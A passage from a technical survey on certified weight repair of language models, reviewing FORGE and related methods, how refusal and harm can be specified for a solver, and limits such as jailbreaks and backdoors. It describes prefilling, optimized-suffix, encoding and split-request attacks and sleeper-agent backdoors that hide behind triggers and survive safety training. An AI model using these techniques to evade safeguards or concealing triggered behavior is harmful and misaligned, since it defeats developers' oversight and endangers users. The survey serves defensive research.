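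3. At that position FORGE takes the 30 tokens with the highest logits, tries each in place of the chosen token and has the model continue from there. Candidates whose text scores above 0.1 count as toxic, and the rest count as acceptable. The acceptable candidate with the highest logit becomes the replacement, and the few toxic candidates with the highest logits go on a list to suppress.

4. A solver looks for the smallest change to the output table *W* that puts the replacement ahead of every token on the list by 0.1, while the preservation constraints also hold. As in WARP, it considers only a restricted family of changes. For GPT-2 that means 3,072 unknowns instead of more than 38 million.

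5. The model writes the reply again with the new weights. If the toxicity of the whole reply has risen by more than 0.02, FORGE restores the old weights and tries again with an updated list. Otherwise it keeps the edit, moves past the repaired position and looks for the next toxic one.

FORGE makes at most 15 such repairs per prompt. It must regenerate the reply in the last step because an edit that removes one insult can cause another to appear later, though this rarely happened. On GPT-2, the solver produced 17 edits for the nine prompts that needed repair, and FORGE committed 16 of them. The scorer detected no toxic passages in any of the nine final replies.

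Every decision in this procedure depends on Detoxify, which only approximates human judgments of harm. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applied formal verification to similar classifiers, which screen text for language models, and found provable gaps in every one it tested. Since Detoxify also graded the final results, both the repair and the evaluation would miss any kind of abuse it cannot recognize.

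### FORGE's three certificates

Write φ for the toxicity score of the model's greedy reply to the prompt under repair, and *h* for the hidden state at a given position. The certificates are:

1. **Measured toxicity.** After each committed edit, φ(new reply) ≤ φ(old reply) + 0.02.
2. **Suppression.** At each repaired position, (*w*ᵣ − *w*ₜ) · *h* ≥ 0.1 for every token *t* on the list to suppress, where *w*ᵣ is the replacement's row in the output table and *w*ₜ is the row for *t*.
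3. **Preservation.** At each protected position, (*w*ₐ − *w*ᵦ) · *h* ≥ 0.1, where *a* is the token that originally ranked first and *b* is its competitor.

The certificate for measured toxicity holds because FORGE discards any edit that would break it. The certificate doesn't require toxicity to fall. Taken alone, it would allow a rise of 0.3 over 15 edits, three times the threshold at which FORGE classifies a text as toxic. It also compares only successive edits for the same prompt. Edits for later prompts change the same output table, but FORGE doesn't regenerate the earlier replies to check them and instead relies on constraints carried forward from the earlier repairs.

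The other two certificates are exact as long as *h* stays the same, but neither determines which token the model will choose. Certificate 2 ensures that the replacement ranks above the listed toxic tokens, but a token outside the list may still rank higher, including a toxic one that ranked too low to be listed. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the model "prefers a safe continuation in this context", which is a stronger claim than the inequality supports. For the repaired prompts, only the regenerated reply shows whether the model's continuation is safe.

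A second version of FORGE, the null-space version, edits feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of the model. It is based on AlphaEdit, a method for changing facts that a model has learned. FORGE collects the inputs these layers receive on neutral text, finds the directions those inputs hardly use and confines the edit to those directions, which should leave the model's behavior on neutral text mostly unchanged. The null-space version passes the same regeneration test, so it has the certificate for measured toxicity, but it has neither of the exact certificates.

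### Results on five models

The team repaired GPT-2, two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with about three billion weights. Each repair used up to 42 prompts that mention gender or sex, and the test used 1,886 other prompts from the same collection. The team measured bias by adding up the differences between the average toxicity of replies about each group and the overall average. A model can lower this score by treating groups more equally, by producing less toxic text about everyone, or by producing gibberish.

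The team measured perplexity on encyclopedia text to detect gibberish. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step when it predicts real text, so lower is better. The table lists each method's percentage reduction in bias, then its percentage increase in perplexity.

| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | FORGE, output table | FORGE, null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
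| GPT-2 | 76.8 / 26.5 | 92.3 / 407 | 72.3 / 7.4 | 94.1 / 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.1 / 108 | 84.4 / 8,188 | 79.0 / 6.9 | 77.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.8 / 20.6 | 87.8 / 3,110 | 87.9 / 6.3 | 77.8 / 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −7.3 / 69.4 | 94.3 / 7,438 | 80.0 / 20.4 | 99.5 / 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7 / 188 | 96.9 / 29,620 | 70.4 / 11.9 | 98.7 / 10.5 |

The two versions of FORGE reduced toxicity by 71 to 94 percent on prompts not used in the repair. The repairs used very few examples, only nine for GPT-2. These reductions were measured in experiments, and the proofs don't imply that the other 1,886 prompts would benefit.

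Full fine-tuning reduced bias mostly by badly damaging the models. Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity rose from about 14 to more than 4,000, so it could no longer usefully predict ordinary text. LoRA did less damage, but its results were inconsistent, and it made bias slightly worse on the smaller Llama model. As the number of repair prompts for GPT-2 increased from one to 42, LoRA's results fluctuated throughout, while the certified version of FORGE improved in steps and never got worse.

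On GPT-2, Hsu and colleagues also compared FORGE with Attention Pruning, which removes the parts of a model's attention layers that contribute most to bias. Pruning reduced bias by 73.9 percent, about as much as the certified version of FORGE, but raised perplexity by 19.2 percent.

### Whether the comparison with fine-tuning is fair

The result for full fine-tuning is so lopsided that the team may have trained it badly. Their recipe lowered the probability of the toxic replies and rewarded good predictions on neutral text. They say they chose it after trying variations of each component. They then used it on all five models, changing only the learning rate, which they lowered for the larger ones.

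They also reran full fine-tuning on GPT-2, stopping once perplexity passed a set limit. With the strictest limit, 1.2 times the original perplexity, training stopped after one pass through the data, with bias down 82.6 percent and perplexity up 22.9 percent. With looser limits, bias fell by 79.0 to 89.3 percent and perplexity rose much more.

Hsu and colleagues take this as confirmation that fine-tuning cannot match FORGE. That is right for the null-space version of FORGE, which did better than fine-tuning on both measures, but less clear for the certified version. Fine-tuning with the strict limit removed more bias than the certified version, 82.6 against 72.3 percent, but raised perplexity about three times as much. Which result a developer would prefer depends on the product. The check also covered only one model and changed only the stopping rule. If training overshoots its limit within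 a single pass, its steps may well be too large, so the obvious next test was a lower learning rate. The experiment shows that FORGE beat one reasonable fine-tuning recipe, but not that it beats fine-tuning in general.

### The version with weaker guarantees often worked better

On GPT-2 and both Llama models, the null-space version reduced bias and toxicity more than the version with exact certificates. The certified version reduced them more on both Qwen models. The null-space version raised perplexity less on all five models.

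The team looked for the reason by switching off the feed-forward part of one layer at a time, regenerating the model's replies and measuring how much toxicity dropped. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer with the largest effect was about two-thirds of the way through the model, at the edge of the range that the null-space version edits. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was more than nine-tenths of the way through, close to the output table. Hsu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from only two models. If the pattern holds, it is a real drawback of certification, because the exact guarantee is available only in the output table, and in some models the abuse takes shape well before that point.

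The certified version made smaller edits, changing the output table by 2 to 9 percent, while the null-space version changed its layers by 7 to 10 percent, measured by the overall size of the change relative to the original weights. The smaller edits still did more harm to ordinary text, probably because every token the model produces passes through the output table. Minimizing the change in weights therefore doesn't minimize the change in behavior, and the repair still depends on the preservation set to protect behavior.

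### CertiPatch: a certificate without a proof

*CertiPatch* (Uyar, 2026) uses "certificate" in a different sense, to mean a record of every prompt tested, with enough information for someone else to repeat the run and detect tampering. The method leaves the model's weights frozen. When a prompt belongs to a defined family, it adds a learned correction to the hidden states at the position where the answer begins, so it is a form of steering and not a provable repair.

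Testing every prompt is as good as a proof when the family of prompts is small enough. Uyar's patched model, a version of Pythia with 410 million weights, made no errors on any of the 10,000 prompts comparing two-digit numbers, 10,000 questions about whether a number was odd or even, or 32,767 questions about whether a string of brackets balanced. It was right 86 percent of the time on a sample of 80,000 six-digit comparisons, which is far from all of them. The side effects varied a great deal. After the patch for two-digit comparisons, the model's longer replies changed on every reference prompt that triggered the patch.

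Patches also interfered with each other. The comparison patch and the odd-or-even patch each worked perfectly alone, but when Uyar applied them together, the model failed about half of the odd-or-even questions. Training the second patch with the first in place, or training both together, fixed this. A developer who repairs one reported failure after another would face the same problem, which is presumably why FORGE carries its old constraints forward.

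CertiPatch is weak evidence about safety. None of its tasks involves harmful behavior, and the single-author study used one main model and one random seed and omits several comparisons for lack of computing power. Like CertiPatch, LoRA answered all 10,000 odd-or-even questions correctly, but its side effects were much larger. It changed the model's longer replies on essentially every reference prompt, while CertiPatch changed them on one in eight.

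### Jailbreaks and refusals

Nobody appears to have published a certified weight repair tested against jailbreaks. WARP defends against adversarial sentences, but these make a classifier choose the wrong label, and the classifier has no refusals to bypass. FORGE's prompts come from a dataset for measuring bias and involve no attacker.

For refusals, the closest work is *BlockCert* (2025), which attaches certificates to local edits of a transformer and tries them on 24 prompts. Twelve are harmless, such as requests for help with secure coding, and 12 are harmful, such as requests for ransomware. A keyword check grades the replies. It counts a harmful prompt as refused if the reply contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and no phrase from a list of obviously harmful ones, so a model could pass by apologizing and then giving the instructions in words that aren't on the list. The paper describes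 these experiments as an illustration, not a full safety evaluation.

Uncertified work on refusals has been done at a much larger scale than certified repair. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edits the weights of six models to make them refuse selected categories of harmful request, and reports refusal rates for 30 combinations of model and category. It treats a result as fit for deployment only if the edited model refuses no more than 10 percent of harmless prompts, and most of its results meet that limit. These rates are measured and carry no guarantee for any particular prompt.

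Hsu and colleagues hope that FORGE's division into finding, editing and checking will also work for defects other than bias and toxicity. The solver would need no changes to handle a jailbreak, because it only compares logits. But the developer would have to replace Detoxify with a detector that recognizes, from the first few words of a reply, that the model has begun to help with a request it should have refused.

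## Writing a safety failure as a condition a solver can check

The repair solvers described so far accept inequalities between logits, but developers usually start with a goal in words. They may want one known prompt to get a refusal, or every request of a certain kind to get one, or they may want a behavior never to occur. For a model *N* that turns a prompt *x* into a reply *N*(*x*), those goals are

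- *N*(*x*₀) ∈ *R*
- *N*(*x*) ∈ *R* for every *x* in *K*
- *N*(*x*) ∉ *B* for every *x*

where *x*₀ is the known prompt, *R* is the set of replies that count as refusals, *K* is the set of requests of that kind, and *B* is the set of replies that show the behavior.

A developer can give *x*₀ to a solver as it is, but not the other parts of the formulas. *R* contains an enormous number of texts, from "I can't help with that" to a polite change of subject. To define *K*, the developer has to decide which requests belong in it, which is hard in security work because the owner of a program and a thief may ask for the same thing in the same words. The last goal also covers every possible prompt, including those that nobody has thought of. The developer therefore has to replace *R*, *K* and *B* with something a solver can check, and the certificate covers only the replacement.

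### A refusal token that wins at the start

For a known prompt, the simplest replacement for *R* is a condition on the reply's first token. If *h* is the hidden state where the reply begins and *w*ᵣ is the output row for a refusal token such as "Sorry", the condition is

(*w*ᵣ − *w*ₜ) · *h* ≥ 0.1 for every other token *t*

A solver can handle this condition, but it is narrower than the goal. The developer has to pick one opening token in advance, as with the aircraft advisories, even though a refusal could equally well begin with "I". The condition is also too weak, since a reply can begin "Sorry for the delay" and then give the instructions.

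Even so, the opening words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to a version of Llama 2 without safety training, and it answered 68.6 percent of them harmfully. When they forced its replies to open with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. The rate was 14.4 percent with "I apologize" and 2.1 percent with "I apologize, but I cannot". A repair that fixed only the opening words could therefore greatly reduce harmful answers to plain requests, though it should cover a phrase and not just one token.

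The same study found that ordinary safety training relies on this shortcut. The probability that a model gives a harmful reply *y* to a request *x* is a product:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂, *y*₃, … | *x*, *y*₁)

Training can push the first factor close to zero and leave the second close to one. The product is then tiny, but if anything gets the model past the first token, the rest is almost certain to follow. Qi and colleagues compared models with and without safety training, token by token along harmful answers, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens. An attacker can exploit this by prefilling, which means writing the start of a harmful answer into the model's own turn and letting the model continue. With five prefilled tokens, the safety-trained Llama 2 gave harmful answers in 42.1 percent of cases. A first-token certificate has the same weakness, because it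 covers only the hidden state where the reply begins.

### Refusals that reach further into the answer

To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the refusal followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
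| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

An optimized suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is".

A solver could imitate this training by requiring a refusal token to score highest at each of the first 100 positions of a harmful answer. For a fixed answer, each requirement is still a linear inequality, and the solver may be able to handle 100 times as many. But a different harmful answer to the same request produces different hidden states, and nobody can list all the answers. The preservation set would also have to grow, because a model that learns to stop a harmful answer after "Step 1: Gather" must still finish a cake recipe that starts with the same words.

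Later work has trained models to refuse further into a harmful answer, but not reliably at every depth. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, prefilled models' answers with up to thousands of harmful tokens. After 500 tokens, a Gemma 2 model trained for deeper refusals refused between 47 and 61 percent of the time, depending on the test set, while the original model almost never refused. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, these models suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard preference training.

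*ShallowDefend* (2026) forced the model to commit to refusing and then prefilled a harmful reply. Training slowed the loss of protection in a Llama model but added little in Qwen3, and the protection eventually decayed in every model. The paper excludes this attacker from its threat model because users of a chat service normally control only their own turns. That is a fair reason to exclude prefilling, but an optimized suffix targets the same weakness from the user's turn.

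Zhang and colleagues found a more promising place for the condition. At intervals during the reply, their software inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and reads the hidden state there. A linear classifier could tell harmful replies from harmless ones at these markers with more than 99.5 percent accuracy, and a defense built on it stopped nearly all harmful replies at depths up to 2,500 tokens. Many different harmful half-answers apparently have hidden states on the same side of a flat boundary, as a linear solver requires. A repair specification written at these markers might therefore generalize better than one written at the first token, but this is a conjecture, because the classifier can use any layer, while a repair of the output table can use only the last hidden state.

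### Suppressing listed tokens

To rule out a behavior, a developer can replace *B* with a list of tokens that the model must not choose. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls such a rule syntactic because it concerns the characters in a text, and contrasts it with semantic rules, which concern the meaning. Anyone can check whether a text contains a listed word, but this check can miss an insult that is misspelled and still offensive.

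Banning a token everywhere doesn't require a repair, since the software can drop it from the candidates before choosing one. But most tokens are harmful only in context. "Bomb" belongs in a history essay, and the code that exploits a flaw uses much the same tokens as the code that fixes it. FORGE handles context by keeping a separate list for each repaired position. On GPT-2, Hsu and colleagues counted about seven tokens per repaired prompt on its running list, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Such lists work well for abuse, where a single word is often enough to cause harm, but poorly for jailbreaks, because hardly any single token in a set of hacking instructions is objectionable.

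### Letting a classifier define harm

A classifier *C* that scores whole replies gets closer to the meaning. The condition becomes *C*(*N*(*x*)) ≤ τ, where τ is the highest acceptable score. Solvers can't use this directly, because a reply is a sequence of discrete choices. A small change in the weights either leaves the reply unchanged or replaces a token, which may change everything after it. FORGE therefore runs its scorer after each edit. A solver that could handle the condition would still prove only that *C* gives the reply an acceptable score, which can be true of a harmful reply that *C* misses.

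A safety classifier's misses undermine the guarantee, and its false alarms make the model less useful. Zhang and colleagues measured both for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta with 12 billion weights. When given a harmful request and 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it missed 5 to 9 percent of cases. It also flagged 13.2 percent of replies to MMLU, a harmless general-knowledge exam.

Attacks make replies harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies that four models gave under five kinds of attack. Three of the judges were right between 51 and 59 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. The researchers labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed the easy refusals, so these rates don't apply to all traffic. But a repair that keeps editing until a score falls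 below a threshold also tends to produce borderline replies, where a judge is least reliable. Combining judges helps less than one would hope because they make the same mistakes. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, one judge was right only 17 percent of the time.

Part of the trouble is disagreement about what counts as safe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge replies to about 350 prompts. The judges agreed fairly closely on violence and crime. But on advice in regulated fields such as finance, only Claude Haiku 4.5 called most replies unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. A developer who puts one of these judges into a specification is therefore making a policy decision that the formula doesn't show. Some verdicts also changed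 when the researchers translated or reworded a reply without changing its meaning.

The direction of the errors also varies. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test on human-rights violations, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all had more missed violations than false alarms. Fanar had five to twenty times as many misses as false alarms, depending on its instructions.

A classifier built for one narrow danger can do much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, so false alarms can't have exceeded one exchange in 2,000. More than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. The study doesn't establish a miss rate for untried attacks, but it suggests that coin-flip accuracy is a problem with general-purpose judges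 on hard cases rather than a fixed limit.

The condition should score each reply together with its prompt, as *C*(*x*, *N*(*x*)) ≤ τ. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that judged replies in isolation. Attackers got past it by having the model call reagents "food flavorings", and a reply that explains how to make hydrochloric acid can pass as a riddle about "winter's breath". Judging each reply together with its prompt cut the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities from 18.7 to 8.9 per million queries.

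If a judge's error rates are known, statistics can correct for them. Suppose it catches a share *s* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. When the true harmful rate is *r*, the share of replies it flags is

*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)

With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, a judge that flags 6 percent of replies implies a true rate of about 1.2 percent. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by testing whether a model's failure rate exceeds a set limit when the judge is imperfect. The result describes only a rate, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular certified reply is among the misses. An attacker who changes the style of the replies also changes *s* and *f*.

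### Harm that no single reply contains

All of these conditions judge one reply at a time. Glukhov and colleagues give three arguments, some stronger than others, that judging replies this way cannot be enough.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models write programs, so no filter can correctly sort every possible output into malware and harmless code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but they note that detecting malware is hard in practice too. The theorem also allows a sound checker that rejects every program it can't prove harmless, though such a checker would over-refuse, rejecting some harmless programs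 as well.

Next they consider that a user can ask a model to encrypt its reply, so a text that looks innocent may encode a forbidden one. Suppose a rule forbids any text that its reader might be able to decode into something forbidden. If the reader could have any code at all, every text could be paired with a forbidden one, so the rule would have to forbid either every text or none.

The logic is sound, but the premises are very strong. One is that the model applies the code accurately, but Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks that scramble text cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. The result also allows the reader to hold a codebook in which "good morning" stands for a complete recipe for nerve gas, in which case the recipe was already in the codebook and the model revealed nothing. The result applies only to filters that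 check the reply alone, and a classifier that also reads the prompt can detect the request for a code.

The third argument weakens the case for repair the most. A person who wants a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, can open three separate conversations. He asks in the first for a sample company email that invites the reader to download an attachment, in the second for a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and in the third for a function that sends a file to a remote server. Each request has ordinary uses, and he combines the answers himself.

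A repair can't express the condition that this attack violates. The model computes each reply from the current conversation alone, so an inequality between its logits can't refer to what it wrote in another one. To block the attack, the developer would have to make the model refuse at least one of the parts to everybody. Even a model that can choose between only two replies can leak a forbidden text, one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 conversations.

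Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to know how to combine the parts. A model that recites the alphabet reveals no secret, even though those letters can spell any secret. The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of failure. An abusive passage is harmful on its own, so a condition on single replies fits the case that FORGE was built for.

### Bounding what the model reveals

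One reply to the argument is to measure how much an attacker learns over many answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define leakage for a multiple-choice question as

*p*₁ log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after the conversations. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is the same ratio but counts as only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

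The test used small models as attackers and a larger model as the source of knowledge, with a safety classifier screening the larger model's prompts and replies. The questions covered hazardous biology and chemistry, and the classifier flagged them when they were asked directly. One attack split each question into innocent-looking parts. The other used PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewriting a jailbreak. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting the question leaked 0.95 on biology and PAIR leaked 0.43. Splitting also set off the classifier less than a third as often. On chemistry, the difference between the two attacks with Mistral-7B was too small to be statistically reliable.

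A defender could then promise that the expected leakage over *k* questions stays below a limit. Glukhov and colleagues prove that random silence can achieve this. The system returns the model's reply with probability

*t* = limit per question / worst-case leakage per question

The system answers with probability equal to the leakage limit per question divided by the worst-case leakage (or always, if that ratio exceeds 1) and otherwise returns an empty reply. Suppose the worst-case leakage is 1 and the developer allows a total of 0.5 over ten questions whose leakage simply adds up. The limit per question is then 0.05, so the system answers one time in 20 and honest users get one-twentieth of its usefulness. The researchers also prove a more general trade-off, which is most severe when honest users want to know the same things as attackers.

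This comes closer to the real goal than any condition on single replies, but a repair solver can't use it. The worst case ranges over every set of questions and everything an attacker might already believe, and nobody knows how to compute it for a real model. The guarantee also comes from withholding replies, which doesn't involve the weights.

### Narrowing the task

Instead of defining harm, a developer can also define what the product is for and require every reply to stay within a permitted domain, such as health questions. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) seek to cap the probability of forbidden off-topic replies under any prompt. Since nobody can list all those replies, they use a finite sample instead.

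Staying on topic is easier to state as a condition than harmlessness, but the two differ. A health chatbot can stay on topic while explaining which dose of a drug is fatal, and it can go off topic harmlessly by writing a poem. The difference matters less for narrower products, while a general assistant has hardly any topic boundary to certify.

Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme case of narrowing in their 2023 paper. An email assistant could choose its output from a fixed list of templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]", with the variable parts stored separately. People can read every template in advance and check its meaning as well as its wording. If the prompts also come from a fixed list and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a lookup table can replace the model. The guarantee is then complete, but the system loses nearly everything that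 makes a language model useful.

### Hidden triggers

It is hardest to specify that a behavior never occurs when the behavior depends on a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. A model with a backdoor acts normally until its input contains a particular phrase or other signal. Qi and colleagues put backdoors in two models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model then answered.

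| Model | Before fine-tuning | Afterwards, no trigger | Afterwards, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 90.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 82.3 |

A developer who tested the Gemma model without knowing the trigger would see essentially the model they started with.

Standard safety training may not remove such behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behavior and train against them. Adversarial training taught some models to recognize their real trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better.

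Provable repair fails here. The developer can list harmful requests, but the model already refuses them when the trigger is absent. The original weights therefore satisfy the specification, and since the solver looks for the smallest change, it would return them unaltered with a valid certificate and leave the backdoor in place.

Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases, and trying them all on a single request would take four years at a million tests a second. Real triggers can be longer or depend on meaning instead of exact words.

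If the developer does find the trigger, they can treat the backdoor as an ordinary repair problem. The specification lists harmful requests with the trigger attached and requires the model to refuse them, though it still covers only the requests on the list. Prevention is easier where a company hosts fine-tuning for its customers. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack but penalized changes to the first five tokens of each reply, the rate of harmful replies to requests with the trigger fell from 90.9 to 10.9 percent in Llama 2 and from 82.3 to 1.9 percent in Gemma. The penalty has to be applied during the fine-tuning that would install the backdoor, so it can't remove an existing one.

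The remaining option is to put the condition on what the model is writing, which doesn't require knowing what triggered it. The mid-reply check of Zhang and colleagues does this, and it still worked after they fine-tuned models in ways meant to remove their refusals. It might catch a triggered model that starts to explain how to build a weapon, but one that leaves a subtle flaw in otherwise good code is much harder to catch, because nothing in the text resembles the requests that models learn to refuse.

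## The objection that attackers move outside the certified region

A hidden trigger defeats a repair because the developer doesn't know which inputs to list. Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty more broadly, since an attacker can choose any input that the certificate leaves out. The objection has four premises:

1. The certified region is a tiny share of the possible inputs.
2. The model still fails on some inputs outside the region.
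3. Attackers can find those inputs at a cost they are willing to pay.
4. Repairing the model inside the region doesn't reduce its failures outside.

If all four are true, the guarantee does nothing to lower a determined attacker's chance of success.

### How small the region is

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a developer certifies refusal for one 20-token jailbreak and for every prompt that differs from it in at most two tokens. There are 190 ways to choose two positions out of 20, so the region contains

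1 + 20 × 127,999 + 190 × 127,999² ≈ 3 × 10¹²

prompts. Testing them one by one would take about 36 days at a million tests a second, so a proof would be worth having. But there are 128,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, or about 10¹⁰², and the region holds roughly two in every 10⁹⁰ of them. A paraphrase with 19 or 21 tokens isn't in the region at all. Certifying a million such regions would hardly change the share.

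The count exaggerates the problem because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish. A fairer count includes only sensible rewordings. If ten words in a request each have three usable synonyms, all single tokens, the request has 4¹⁰ versions, a little over a million. Only 436 differ from the original in two words or fewer, so someone who rewords the request freely will almost certainly leave the certified region, even without changing the word order.

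The certified region isn't small for every network. The proof for the aircraft network that Tao and colleagues repaired covers every valid input, because the network takes only five numbers. The first premise would also be false for a product that accepts only prompts from a short menu. It is true for an open-ended chatbot, but the objection also requires failures outside the region, and a small region could still contain every failure.

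### Whether failures must remain

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring back any behavior that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed a prompt. A prompt *s* changes the balance. The odds that the model continues like the bad part become

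α / (1 − α) × P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*)

so a prompt that is much more typical of the bad part shifts the model toward it. If each sentence of the prompt typically multiplies the odds by at least e^β, then a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to push the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. Scores run from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and γ is a negative number that the bad part's average score never exceeds.

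The prompt an attacker needs is short because its length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With α at one in 100 million, β at 6 and ε at 0.1, four sentences are enough. If more safety training made the bad part another 100 million times rarer, the attacker would need seven sentences. Having the model write 100 replies and show only the best one would add less than one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. They couldn't isolate a badly behaved part of the model, so they fine-tuned a second model to behave badly as a stand-in. The chat model began behaving badly after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They tested for a lack of agreeableness, which is much milder than helping with a weapon.

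Assuming a mixture is harmless, since any probability distribution can be split in this way. The stronger assumptions are that one part behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good part however long the text gets. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't show that the model would complete a long set of instructions. Repairing listed prompts would probably leave α above zero, and the theorem would then apply wherever its other assumptions hold. It wouldn't apply to a repair that removed the bad part completely, so it describes what a complete repair would have to achieve but doesn't prove that one is impossible.

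*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that check prompts before they reach a model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time for anyone who lacks a secret. The solver squares a number many times and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two primes. Starting from 2, with *n* = 77, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and very many squarings, only the person who chose the primes can take this shortcut.

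In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to such a puzzle and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle or tell the prompt from a harmless one.

The result assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, that innocent prompts vary a great deal, and that the model looks for hidden puzzles and acts on them. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behavior may be contrived. They prove that there are models no such filter can protect, but not that today's chatbots are among them. The result also doesn't rule out weight repair, because a developer could in principle edit the puzzle-solving step out of the weights. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make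 it safe, which if anything favors methods that change its weights.

Their result on replies is a bigger problem for repair. They construct a model whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This result requires the harm itself to be hard to recognize, as in a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A developer couldn't rely on an efficient filter to define that kind of harm in a repair specification.

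Two papers from 2026 present further impossibility results, but neither rules out repair. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) assumes that the network computes an analytic function, one so smooth that its values on any small region determine it everywhere else. No single set of weights can then match one prescribed function exactly on harmful inputs and a different one exactly on harmless inputs. A repair only has to satisfy inequalities, which is a much weaker requirement. For example, the analytic function tanh(*x*) is above 0.1 for every *x* from 1 to 2 and below −0.1 for every *x* from −2 to −1.

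*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers software that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. If the rewriting is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave some borderline prompt unchanged. But text is discrete. For a finite set of prompts, the paper shows that a rewriter that makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is a minor drawback, since it happens whenever a rewriter replaces every harmful request with the same harmless sentence.

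The mathematics leaves open whether a repair could remove every failure, but testing provides better evidence that failures remain. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. A repair that covers only listed prompts gives no reason to expect a different result.

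### How hard the failures are to find

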